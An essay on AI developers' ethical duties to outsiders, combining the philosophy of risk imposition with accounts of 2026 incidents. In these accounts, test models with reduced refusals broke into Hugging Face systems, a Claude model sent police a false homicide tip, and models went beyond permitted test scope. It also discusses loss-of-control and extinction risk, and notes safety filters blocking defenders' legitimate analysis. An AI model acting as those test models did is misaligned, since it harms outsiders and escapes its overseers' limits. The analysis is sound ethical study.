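# Do AI developers have ethical responsibilities to society at large when they build dangerous capabilities?

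## What does it mean for developers to answer to society?

AI developers' responsibilities to society at large are the duties, if any, that they have to people who never bought, used or agreed to their AI systems. A developer here is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current ability and decides on their use and release. Whether such duties exist matters most for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, that could cause grave harm on a large scale through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Contracts and statutes set out most of what a developer owes its customers, employees and shareholders, but what it owes everyone else is disputed, and the dispute draws on moral philosophy, economics and law.

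### Incidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026 two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had affected outsiders during tests.

In mid-July, security staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, found an intruder in part of the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whether the intruder had also reached customers' or partners' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which let software into an account, and to review recent activity. It also informed the police and apologised to its users for the disruption. It knew that the intruder was an AI agent, a system that carries out long series of actions on its own, but did not know whose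 agent it was.

Five days later OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that the intruder was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been testing them internally for skill at cyberattacks and had reduced some of their usual refusals for the tests. It called the incident "unprecedented". Its security team had also noticed the activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the intrusion when the two companies made contact. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services, plus a few more in other tests, and that it was notifying the owners. It deactivated the prototype, brought in outside advisers and promised a technical report. It thanked Hugging Face for its collaboration and gave it access to a programme for trusted security users. The statement contains no apology or mention of compensation.

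In the second case, a smaller model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, was undergoing a more ordinary test. On July 18 it sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website of the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families and investigators", the department said. Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), said the model appeared only to have been producing example content, and had not tried to mislead anyone in pursuit of a goal.

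Other disclosures followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic didn't find one of these cases, from January, until August because its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases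 on websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that the public downloads, and no detective followed the false tip. These cases are therefore poor evidence about catastrophes, but they suggest that when a developer tests a dangerous capability, the people exposed can include outsiders who had no say in the test.

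### Risk, harm and third parties

A harm is a setback to a person's interests, such as the loss of life, health, property or reputation. A risk is a chance of harm, and its size depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Risk imposition is an act that raises another person's chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. If a person's probability of some harm is *p*₀ without the act and *p*₁ with it, the act imposes a risk of *p*₁ − *p*₀.

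The Philadelphia tip imposed a risk but had very little effect. A detective might have spent days on it, or a stranger might have fallen under suspicion. Neither happened, because the tip ended up among the spam on the police website, through no action of Anthropic's. Anthropic imposed the same risk on July 18 as it would have if the tip had reached an investigator.

It is hard to decide what counts as "without the act" in this subtraction. If a rival company would have built the same system a month later, *p*₀ is already high, and the difference any one developer makes may look close to zero. Much of the argument about competition between developers is about whether that is the right comparison.

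A third party is a person who may be harmed by a system without being its maker, customer or user. Hugging Face's users are a slightly clearer example than Hugging Face itself, whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, mentioned working with OpenAI on other topics. Many of those users had to change their access tokens because of a test at OpenAI, a company they may never have dealt with. Whether someone is a third party depends on the system in question. A person who paid for ChatGPT and kept files at Hugging Face was both OpenAI's customer and a third party to its July test.

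### Four senses of responsibility

People who say a developer is responsible for such an incident may mean that the developer had a duty to take care, must explain itself, deserves blame, or should pay.

The duty to take care concerns what a developer does beforehand. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took the precaution of instructing the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, enter personal details or send anything that could do damage. But Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Whether that gap was a breach of duty depends on what a careful tester would have foreseen. A model sent to random web pages will eventually come across forms, some of them sensitive, so the case for a breach is fairly strong. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring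 catches this kind of behaviour.

Answerability is the duty to give people reasons for what one has done or is about to do to them. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Answering for Crime* (2007), distinguishes it from liability. Someone who must answer for an act may have a good answer, in which case they owe nothing more. Duff also stresses that one answers to somebody in particular, who has the standing to ask. A developer that publishes a general report has informed the public but may still not have answered to the people its system affected.

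The Philadelphia case shows how care and answerability connect. According to Bot Mutiny, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28. That was 72 days after the model sent it. The police say Anthropic notified them on October 7, nine days after the discovery; Anthropic gives October 8 and says it notified them as soon as its technical review was complete. The department called the delay "in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Most of that delay came from the failure to detect the tip. Weak monitoring is a lapse of care, and it also makes answering impossible, since a company cannot explain an act of its system that it has not noticed. The last nine days concern only answerability, and a company could reasonably defend them. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that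 police officials eventually met with Anthropic's representatives.

An answer is also worth more if somebody else can check it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure and said it underlined the need for independent verification. By late July, Fortune (2026) reported, security researchers and executives were already pressing OpenAI to publish its side of the Hugging Face story. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour and publish their own findings, along with the terms they had worked under.

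Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly without an adequate excuse. The injured party's reaction doesn't reliably show who deserves it. The Philadelphia police publicly criticised Anthropic, while Delangue thanked OpenAI after a far more serious intrusion and concluded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. It would be odd to infer from these reactions that Anthropic was more to blame. Talk of runaway machines can also shift blame away from people. The headline of Cameron (2026), *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, attributes the misconduct to the agent. But OpenAI chose the test, reduced the models' refusals and designed the enclosure that failed to contain them, so any blame for those choices belongs to the company and its staff.

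Liability to pay determines who bears the cost of harm, and it can exist without blame. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for an injury it causes, however carefully the keeper locked the cage. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised parts of its systems, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists. It also lost time unexpectedly when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models and the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. They had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weights model that anyone can download and run. The attacking models were running with their refusals reduced. A person could think OpenAI blameless and still think it should bear these costs. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's October cases, a model drew data from a state agency's database without paying the agency's fee, which is owed regardless of who was at fault.

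The relative importance of the four senses changes as the possible harm grows. Compensation works well for a compromised server, but badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, and not at all if nobody is left to receive the money. Blame has the same limit. For the worst risks, care and answerability matter most, and developers have to answer to society before they act.

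### The narrow view and the wide view

The American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of a narrow view of corporate responsibility in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*. On this view, a firm must obey the law and deal honestly. Beyond that, its managers should serve its owners, which normally means making money by selling customers what they want. Friedman argued, for example, that a manager who cuts pollution by more than the law requires, and by more than is in the company's own interest, is spending other people's money.

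The best argument for the narrow view is that managers lack the authority to choose public goals and fund them with company money. A manager who does this is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, and nobody elected the manager to do either. Legislatures exist for that purpose, and voters and courts check them. The argument has real force for AI, because an executive who weighs the chance of a disaster against the chance of curing diseases, on behalf of everyone alive, is making a decision that belongs to government and has no mandate to make it, even with good intentions.

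But Friedman's essay offers developers less support than it might seem to. He expects managers to conform to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom", and few customs are better established than the rule against endangering strangers. His case for markets also rests on voluntary exchange, in which people can refuse deals they expect to lose by, but third parties cannot refuse the risks that a deal imposes on them. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman called such spillovers "neighborhood effects" and counted them among the reasons for government to act. The narrow view therefore leaves the protection of third parties to the law, so they are only as well protected as the law at the time makes them.

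The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas defended a much wider view in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argues that earlier ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries because the effects of action seldom reached further. Modern technology can alter the conditions of life for everyone, including people not yet born, and some of the changes are irreversible. In his account, anyone with power over something vulnerable is responsible for it. A parent is responsible for an infant because the infant's life depends on the parent, and this requires no agreement between them.

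Jonas then asks whether anyone may gamble with what belongs to others. He concedes that everyone has to do so to some degree, because every act has effects that nobody foresees. But he holds that no one may stake the existence of humanity. People may risk their own lives, but no person or generation owns the human future. Jonas allows a leader to run terrible risks to save a nation from destruction, but not for the sake of progress, reasoning that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

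The strongest argument for Jonas's position is that no one could put right a mistake that caused extinction. After other disasters, the survivors can compensate victims, punish the guilty and rewrite the rules. Societies have learned to handle aircraft, medicines and reactors largely by studying accidents, but that method cannot handle a risk that might leave no survivors.

Jonas's rule has two weaknesses. First, it sets no threshold of probability. For decisions of this kind, Jonas wants people to treat a serious possibility of ruin as a certainty, which gives them little help in telling a real danger from a remote one, and estimates of the danger from AI vary enormously. Second, developers can claim his exception for themselves. If advanced AI would prevent a pandemic or a war that might otherwise destroy humanity, then declining to build it is also a gamble. But the exception applies only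 if AI offers a rescue rather than an improvement, and most of the benefits that developers advertise, such as faster science and higher incomes, are improvements.

Friedman and Jonas would agree about most of the 2026 incidents. Breaking into another company's servers violates the rules that Friedman takes for granted, and people can object to a false murder tip without a theory of humanity's future. They would disagree about a developer that breaks no law, pleases its customers, and builds something with a small chance of killing everyone. Friedman would look to the legislature to stop the developer, while Jonas holds that the developer must stop itself.

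### The argument in outline

A case for duties to everyone can be weaker than Jonas's and still go well beyond Friedman's. It does not need an absolute ban on any class of risk. Its premises are these:

1. A developer that builds a dangerous capability raises the chance of grave harm to everyone, third parties included.
2. Anyone who raises the chance of grave harm to other people needs a justification for doing so, and owes that justification to the people exposed.
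3. The candidate justifications are that the risk is small, that the people exposed stand to benefit, that they have consented, and that someone else would build the capability anyway.
4. If none of these holds for the people exposed, either alone or together with the others, the developer wrongs them by building the capability.
5. Developers build from a common inheritance, the knowledge, language and culture that many generations made, and this may give everyone a further claim on them.
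6. Developers control the safeguards, meaning whatever stands between the capability and harm, from secured model files to the decision not to release, and this control may bring further duties.

The first premise is a factual claim, and the incidents support only part of it. They show that a system under test can reach people far outside the company, but not that it can endanger all of them. They also give a reason to base the premise on building rather than release. The prototype in the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a duty to third parties that began at release would not have protected Hugging Face.

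The argument's moral force comes mostly from Premise 2. Even by itself, it would require developers to give outsiders their justification and let them examine it, however good that justification was. Critics reply that the premise is too demanding, because every driver raises the chance of death for every pedestrian on the route, and no driver explains the journey to them. Anyone who defends the premise must explain either how building a dangerous capability differs from driving to work or what already justifies the driving.

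What OpenAI wrote about the July intrusion contains undeveloped versions of two of the candidates in premise 3. OpenAI argued that models skilled at cyberattacks should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, which is an appeal to benefit. It also expected such incidents to become more common as capable models spread, which could easily lead to the claim that the danger would have arrived anyway. Both points have some merit, but they are about security in general, and a Hugging Face user who had to replace a token could fairly ask what either had to do with their own exposure.

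The fourth premise leaves room for combinations. A risk too large to excuse as trivial might be acceptable to people who gain a great deal from it, and a benefit too small to count as compensation might be enough if the risk is tiny. A critic of the developers therefore has to show that the candidates fail in combination as well as individually.

The last two premises do not depend on the failure of the others. A claim from common inheritance, if sound, would hold even for a harmless system, because it concerns what the developer used, not what it endangered. This claim would also belong more naturally to the public as a whole than to each person separately, whereas the first four premises describe something owed to each individual at risk. The claim from control of safeguards starts from the fact that the developer alone controls some protections. Hugging Face could repair its own systems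 and warn its users, but it could not have kept the refusals switched on in a test it did not know was running.

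## Does exposing people to a risk wrong them if no harm follows?

A drunk driver speeds down a residential street, passes several people walking and gets home without hitting anyone. Almost everyone would say that the driver acted badly, but it is hard to say what complaint the people on the street have. None of them was left worse off, and anyone who didn't notice the car felt no fear. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk". If pure risks wrong nobody, then a developer whose dangerous system happens never to hurt anyone owed nobody a justification for building it, and the second premise of the argument for duties to everyone fails.

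In "Imposing Risks", reprinted in 1986, Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Yet she caused the death by turning on the stove, so the same act seems both permissible and forbidden. One solution is to judge the act only by its prospects at the time, in which case she did nothing she ought not to have done. Another is to judge it only by its result, which makes turning on the stove a wrong, though a blameless one. On this second view, the drunk driver's trip did not wrong anyone, since no harm followed.

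In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) considers someone who plays Russian roulette on a man who doesn't notice and never finds out. The gun does not fire. Thomson argues that the man has suffered no harm, because a small chance of death is not itself a harm, even though people may well prefer a certain bruise to it. She still thinks the act was wrong, because it imposed a high risk and nothing in the circumstances excused it. But she thinks she can explain this without supposing that the man had any right against the risk. If she is right, an act can be wrong without wronging the person it endangers. The public could then say that a reckless AI developer had acted wrongly even if no one was harmed, but no individual could claim to have been wronged.

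This position is weakest on self-defence. Martin Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that the victim or a bystander may use force to stop the player, that the state may punish the player afterwards, and that no amount of fun could justify the game. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right. It would be strange if a bystander were allowed to break the player's arm to protect a victim who had no claim to be safe from the player.

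### The problem of paralysis

The simplest explanation of the roulette case is that people have a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, but that right would also cover tiny risks. Smith gives the example of making toast, which creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills the neighbour. Anyone who makes toast therefore infringes the neighbour's right. If nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may make toast, drive, cook or do nearly anything else near other people. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in a 2012 survey of the philosophy of risk, call this the problem of paralysis. The obvious alternative is to drop rights and compare total benefits with total harms, but that would allow a few people to bear a grave risk whenever enough others gained.

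Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked how slight a chance of harm must be before imposing it stops violating a person's rights. He considered a rule under which an act violates someone's rights whenever its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition in which Nozick was working holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so that value can't be more than a penny. Suppose a death counts as a loss of ten million dollars. A penny is a billionth of that, so the rule would forbid any act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, which might well include everyday acts such as making toast. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for that tradition to decide which risks violate rights.

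A higher threshold would permit making toast, but it would also permit acts that it shouldn't. Suppose that people have a right only against risks of death above one in 500,000. Smith describes someone who picks a revolver at random from a set of 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of death is one in 600,000. Under this threshold, the stranger would have no complaint, even though anyone watching would feel entitled to stop the shooter.

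Thresholds also go wrong when a risk is spread across many people. David McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997) describes a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. A threshold between those two figures would make dumping it in the pond a violation and pouring it into the river acceptable. Yet the expected number of deaths from the river is one, and if the individual risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is about 63 percent.

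In *Rights and Risk*, Dennis McKerlie (1986) describes cases where one person repeatedly imposes small risks on the same victim, or several people each impose one. Each act stays below the threshold, but the combined risk becomes high. AI development could easily follow both patterns, since each developer releases one model after another and several developers work in parallel. McKerlie concludes that a morality based on rights cannot handle risk satisfactorily.

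Smith's own solution keeps a threshold but replaces probability with how much special explanation the harm would need if it happened. If a toaster killed the man next door, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak, and why nobody raised the alarm. If the revolver killed the stranger, the only explanation needed would be that the bullet had to be somewhere. So Smith counts the roulette as high-risk, however many revolvers there are, and the toast as low-risk. Spreading a high risk across a group does not make it low-risk for every member, because if somebody's death would be normal, meaning it would need no special explanation, then at least one particular member's death would be normal too.

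That result is elegant, but driving is a problem for it. In a large country some road deaths every year are normal, so traffic as a whole puts at least one person at high risk in Smith's sense. He could reply that the right covers only single acts by single people, but then it would again fail to cover McKerlie's combined risks. An AI catastrophe is also hard to place on Smith's scale. People who think nobody knows how to control advanced AI would find a loss of control unsurprising. Developers would say that several safeguards would have to fail first, and that each failure would need explaining.

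### Rights that can give way

McCarthy sets no threshold and accepts that even making toast infringes the neighbour's right, but he denies that infringing a right is always wrong. A man who will die without a drug may take some from a neighbour who has plenty and is away on holiday, though he should make up for it later. Following Thomson, McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible when the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who has the right. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm plus a one-in-ten chance of a twenty-unit harm makes a burden of three units. Very little good is therefore enough to justify making toast, while speeding needs a reason such as a critically injured passenger.

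Smith objects that this trivialises rights, since it would be odd if a mere preference for toast over bread could outweigh one. He also doubts that McCarthy can distinguish everyday risks from roulette. McCarthy compares a Sunday drive for pleasure, which exposes Jones to a one-in-a-million risk of death, with a game of roulette that gives the same pleasure and exposes Jones to the same risk. He suggests that the game is worse because the player intends to put Jones at risk, whereas the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who plays roulette on his neighbour because someone offers him toast for doing so. This man wants only the toast, yet he behaves hardly better than someone who plays for fun. The reply is convincing, so a developer cannot excuse a serious risk by saying that it never meant to endanger anyone.

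When a right is outweighed, its holder is usually still owed something. McCarthy argues that a person who imposes a risk can meet this obligation either by paying everyone exposed or by guaranteeing to compensate anyone who is harmed. Under the guarantee, each exposed person's expected loss is *p* × (*H* − *C*), where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the harm and *C* is the payment. If the payment fully makes up for the harm, the expected loss is zero, whatever the probability. McCarthy favours the guarantee for most risks because it involves far fewer payments and nobody has to work out the probability in advance.

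But a guarantee of compensation is useful only if the person giving it can pay. Nozick asked whether a society may forbid risky acts to people who could not pay if things went wrong. Forbidding these acts would take away much of their ordinary freedom, which brings back a form of paralysis. But if society allows them, Nozick asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" Sune Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems both with thresholds and with rights that others may override if they pay compensation. He concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can supply an adequate threshold.

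In *Risk and Rights*, Klaus Steigleder (2012) argues that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. To decide between these rights, he considers the effects of a general permission or ban. He calls risks W-risks if generally permitting them would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed, and imposing these risks requires a sufficient reason. F-risks are those where a general ban would restrict people's freedom too much.

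Toast and careful driving look like F-risks. Building an AI system that could kill on a large scale looks like a W-risk, because a ban would restrict a small number of companies. Their customers would lose something, but most ordinary activity would be unaffected. Steigleder's approach has the disadvantage of depending almost entirely on what counts as a sufficient reason. But the second premise requires only that developers owe a justification to the people they expose to risk, and a right to a sufficient reason is enough for that.

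### What is bad about risk itself

Even a carefully limited right needs some explanation of what it protects. If risk is itself a harm, the people on the drunk driver's street were harmed. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein takes this view and, as Steigleder reports, distinguishes "risk-harms" from "outcome-harms". Stephen Perry is her main opponent in Steigleder's account. If a quarter of the men exposed to a toxin at work fall seriously ill, an observer may give each man a 25 percent risk. But Perry argues that in a deterministic world, some of the men have characteristics that mean the toxin will make them ill, and the others do not. The 25 percent figure reflects the observer's ignorance and does not make any man worse off. By the same reasoning, an AI system either would have escaped control or would not, and a person who was never going to die from it lost nothing. Perry nevertheless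 thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people, because they have a secondary interest in the safety of their most important interests.

Kritika Maheshwari (2021) defends a narrower version of the harm view, arguing that it is plausible only where the risk has harmful effects on the people who bear it, such as distress. Many people fear AI, so some of them may already have a complaint of this kind. But if distress were all that mattered, a developer could avoid wronging anyone by keeping its most dangerous work secret, while a company that honestly published its worries would wrong people by frightening them. Nozick raised this difficulty in a footnote, asking whether someone who imposes a risk could give everyone tranquillisers to calm their fear.

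The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a person exposed to a risk loses autonomy. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps in the trap, it removes the option of stepping there safely, whether or not the person who loses that option knows about it. This fits the drunk driver well, because for a few seconds a pedestrian could not have crossed the street safely, even if they had no wish to cross.

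In *The Morality of Risking*, a review of Oberdiek's book, Kenneth Simons (2018) imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and the risk is the same whatever the patient chooses to do. Yet the surgeon has plainly done the patient a serious wrong. Simons suspects that people mind the danger of death rather than the narrower range of choices.

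A risk of extinction closely resembles the sponge. If an AI system might kill everyone, a person can't avoid the risk by staying at home, moving to another country or giving up computers. Oberdiek could say that the system makes every option unsafe at once. But if the risk is small, people will go on working and raising children much as before, and it is odd to say that they have lost all their options. His account explains local dangers much better than universal ones.

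*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) starts from complaints about Google's experimental self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where residents slashed the cars' tyres and threw rocks at them in 2018. One father, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife objected that nobody had asked them if they wanted to take part in the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm explain such complaints through domination, republican political theorists' term for living at the mercy of someone else's will. An enslaved person whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. Similarly, a company dominates people if it can put them at risk as it pleases and they cannot avoid, resist or contest this.

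Of these accounts, domination comes closest to outsiders' complaint against AI developers. Hugging Face's users couldn't object to OpenAI's test in July because they didn't know about it. Unlike Oberdiek's account, the domination account also applies easily to the risk of extinction. If a company can decide, without effective checks, whether to risk everyone's life, it already has power over everyone, whatever happens later.

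The objection that a neighbour also has unchecked power over the toaster can be answered, because neighbours have the same power over each other and fire regulations limit them all. A more serious objection is that domination explains what is wrong with unchecked power better than what is wrong with risk. Suppose an elected government held proper hearings and then approved a project with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. The developer's power would no longer be unchecked, but the people exposed would still have a grave complaint. So domination can explain only part of the wrong, and the danger itself must explain the rest.

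A sceptic will say that danger matters only because it may lead to harm, so nobody has a complaint when no harm follows. The people on the drunk driver's street lost nothing they can name, and Simons's point about the surgeon also suggests that the real concern is death. McCarthy concedes that there is a good case for judging acts by their actual consequences, although he judges them by their expected consequences. The best argument for his view is that people have to decide what to do before they know how it will turn out, so a rule that depends entirely on the outcome can't guide them.

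With ordinary dangers, the sceptic can at least say that anyone who is harmed will then have a claim. That reply fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to make one. The sceptic could still be right, but must accept that a developer that risked everyone's life without killing anyone has wronged no one, however high the risk was.

### Why compensation fails for extinction

Compensation makes the risks of many useful activities tolerable. Endörfer (2025) notes that prohibiting highly beneficial activities would be a great loss, and regards compensation for the harms they cause as an important part of a compromise. Drivers, for example, may use the roads, but they or their insurers pay if they injure someone.

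Compensation works less well when the victim dies, because the victim can't enjoy the money. Nozick proposed that the law could grant a payment to the estate of anyone a risky activity kills. While still alive, a person could sell the right to this payment to a company that buys many such rights. The price would be at most the payment multiplied by the probability of death, so someone with a one-in-10,000 chance of a million-dollar estate payment could get up to 100 dollars to spend now. This would not fully compensate those who died, but everyone might find it a reasonably satisfactory arrangement beforehand.

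If the risk is extinction, no sensible buyer would give anything for the right to payment, because it would fall due only when nobody was left to pay or collect. In McCarthy's terms, *C* is zero, and each person bears the full expected loss *p* × *H*. His guarantee to compensate victims afterwards is therefore worthless, which leaves only payment in advance to everyone exposed. But paying in advance requires somebody to know the probability, which the guarantee made unnecessary. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, explain why this is so hard for events that happen only once. If a probability is a frequency in a long series, a unique event has none of its own, and if it is a degree of belief, informed people may differ widely. A developer that paid according to its own estimate would be setting the price for risking other people's lives.

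Full compensation can also be impossible after a disaster that leaves survivors, if the damage is greater than anyone could repair. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm when the harm would exceed what people could realistically repair. By this test, an AI developer that could restore a hacked server and pay its owner may be able to justify a small risk of hacking one. But no developer could repair a continent's ruined electricity grid or make up for the deaths that followed, so a promise to pay for the damage can't justify risking it.

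### Does the answer for driving also cover AI?

Suppose some threshold does excuse careful drivers. A developer might claim the same excuse if its system gave each person no more than the one-in-a-million risk that Jones bears on a Sunday. But if eight billion people each bear a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same event, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A threshold based only on each person's own risk would excuse both the system and the drive past Jones's house.

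Drivers also have defences that developers lack. Most people who face the risks of traffic create similar risks for others, and the American legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to exchange such normal risks of death. Members of the public have no comparable power to endanger a developer. Drivers can also insure against most of the harm they might do, but developers could not insure against causing extinction.

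Philosophers wanted a threshold because a right against every risk would bring ordinary life to a halt. A right against being exposed to a serious chance of extinction would restrict only a few projects and leave people free to cook and drive. Holm concludes that this paralysis seems fatal to a general right against risk, but the objection has much less force against the narrower right.

The narrower right must still allow some small chance of extinction. If it allowed none, it might stop a laboratory from studying dangerous viruses to make vaccines, since nobody can completely rule out a disastrous leak. But the need to permit toast and driving is no reason to allow extinction risks as high as the risks those activities carry. Nozick considered lowering the permitted probability as the harm becomes more severe. Under such a rule, a probability of death that is acceptable for one pedestrian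 could be far too high for everyone at once.

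## How large a risk may be imposed on everyone?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a family in a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. In real life, the passengers refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Millions of people would find the model useful, but there was some chance that it would be able and inclined to take control of the world or kill everyone.

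Häggström notes three differences that he thinks give Altman more reason for restraint than the taxi driver. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a new AI model will cause a disaster, eight billion lives are at stake rather than a few, and the driver asks the passengers first. It is less clear that the number of lives calls for more restraint, because GPT-5 could also do far more good than saving five minutes, as Häggström acknowledges. OpenAI released the model that month and humanity survived, but that doesn't settle whether the release was acceptable, just as landing the jump wouldn't show that the driver was right to try it.

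### Multiplying small chances by vast losses

Häggström accepts some risk, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War in 1914. He would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction, so the acceptable limit must be somewhere above that. A one-in-a-million chance seems too high to him, because with eight billion people alive it means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

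But he does not say that this calculation settles the matter. Multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to absurd conclusions, a problem familiar from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slight chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who would have lived later, the expected deaths rise from 8,000 to ten billion, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth. Some of Bostrom's other estimates, which include people living in distant galaxies or as computer simulations, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths, and taking them literally would rule out even everyday acts such as crossing a street.

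The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in a 2024 paper that every theory of how to weigh tiny chances of enormous gains has at least one of three implications, all hard to accept. The first is that people should give up any sure benefit, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. The second is that people may pass up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

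This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. It concerns probabilities so small that people have no experience of handling them, whereas regulators routinely handle risks of one in 100,000 or one in a million. If the risk is 1 or 10 percent, the case for caution doesn't depend on future generations or unusual arithmetic. Häggström himself now regards future generations as an impractical detour in this debate, since the risk of dying gives people alive today enough reason to object.

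### The Faust parameter

In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, introduced the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*. He defined it as the maximum probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as the true quantum theory of gravity or what preceded the Big Bang. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". With eight billion people alive, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

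In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2 percent was the risk he would accept, which some readers had mistaken for a forecast. When asked for a forecast, he happened to give about the same number for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Häggström describes the parameter in terms of this wider hope that AI will rescue people from other dangers. That hope is a better reason to accept a risk than curiosity, but its strength depends on how large the other dangers are and whether AI would reduce them.

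A Faust parameter is the highest risk one person would accept. Someone who cares little about quantum gravity might put theirs near zero, while Bostrom has calculated break-even risks far above 2 percent for people who stand to gain much longer lives. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. Aaronson's willingness to take a 2 percent risk doesn't entitle a developer to impose that risk on Häggström.

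### How risks add up over many releases

A limit of 2 percent also means little unless it specifies whether it covers each release or all of them together. If Altman may take a 2 percent risk with GPT-5, he may presumably do so again with GPT-6 and GPT-7, and his competitors may do the same with their models. If each release carries an independent probability *p* of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 percent per release, that chance is about 82 percent after ten releases and falls below half, to about 49 percent, after 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2 percent, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

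*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea as a half-life. If a chance *p* of permanently losing control recurs at intervals of length *τ*, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after *τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*). With a 2 percent risk every month, that takes a little over 34 months. Halving the frequency doubles the time, so slower releases would add some safety even if no single model became safer.

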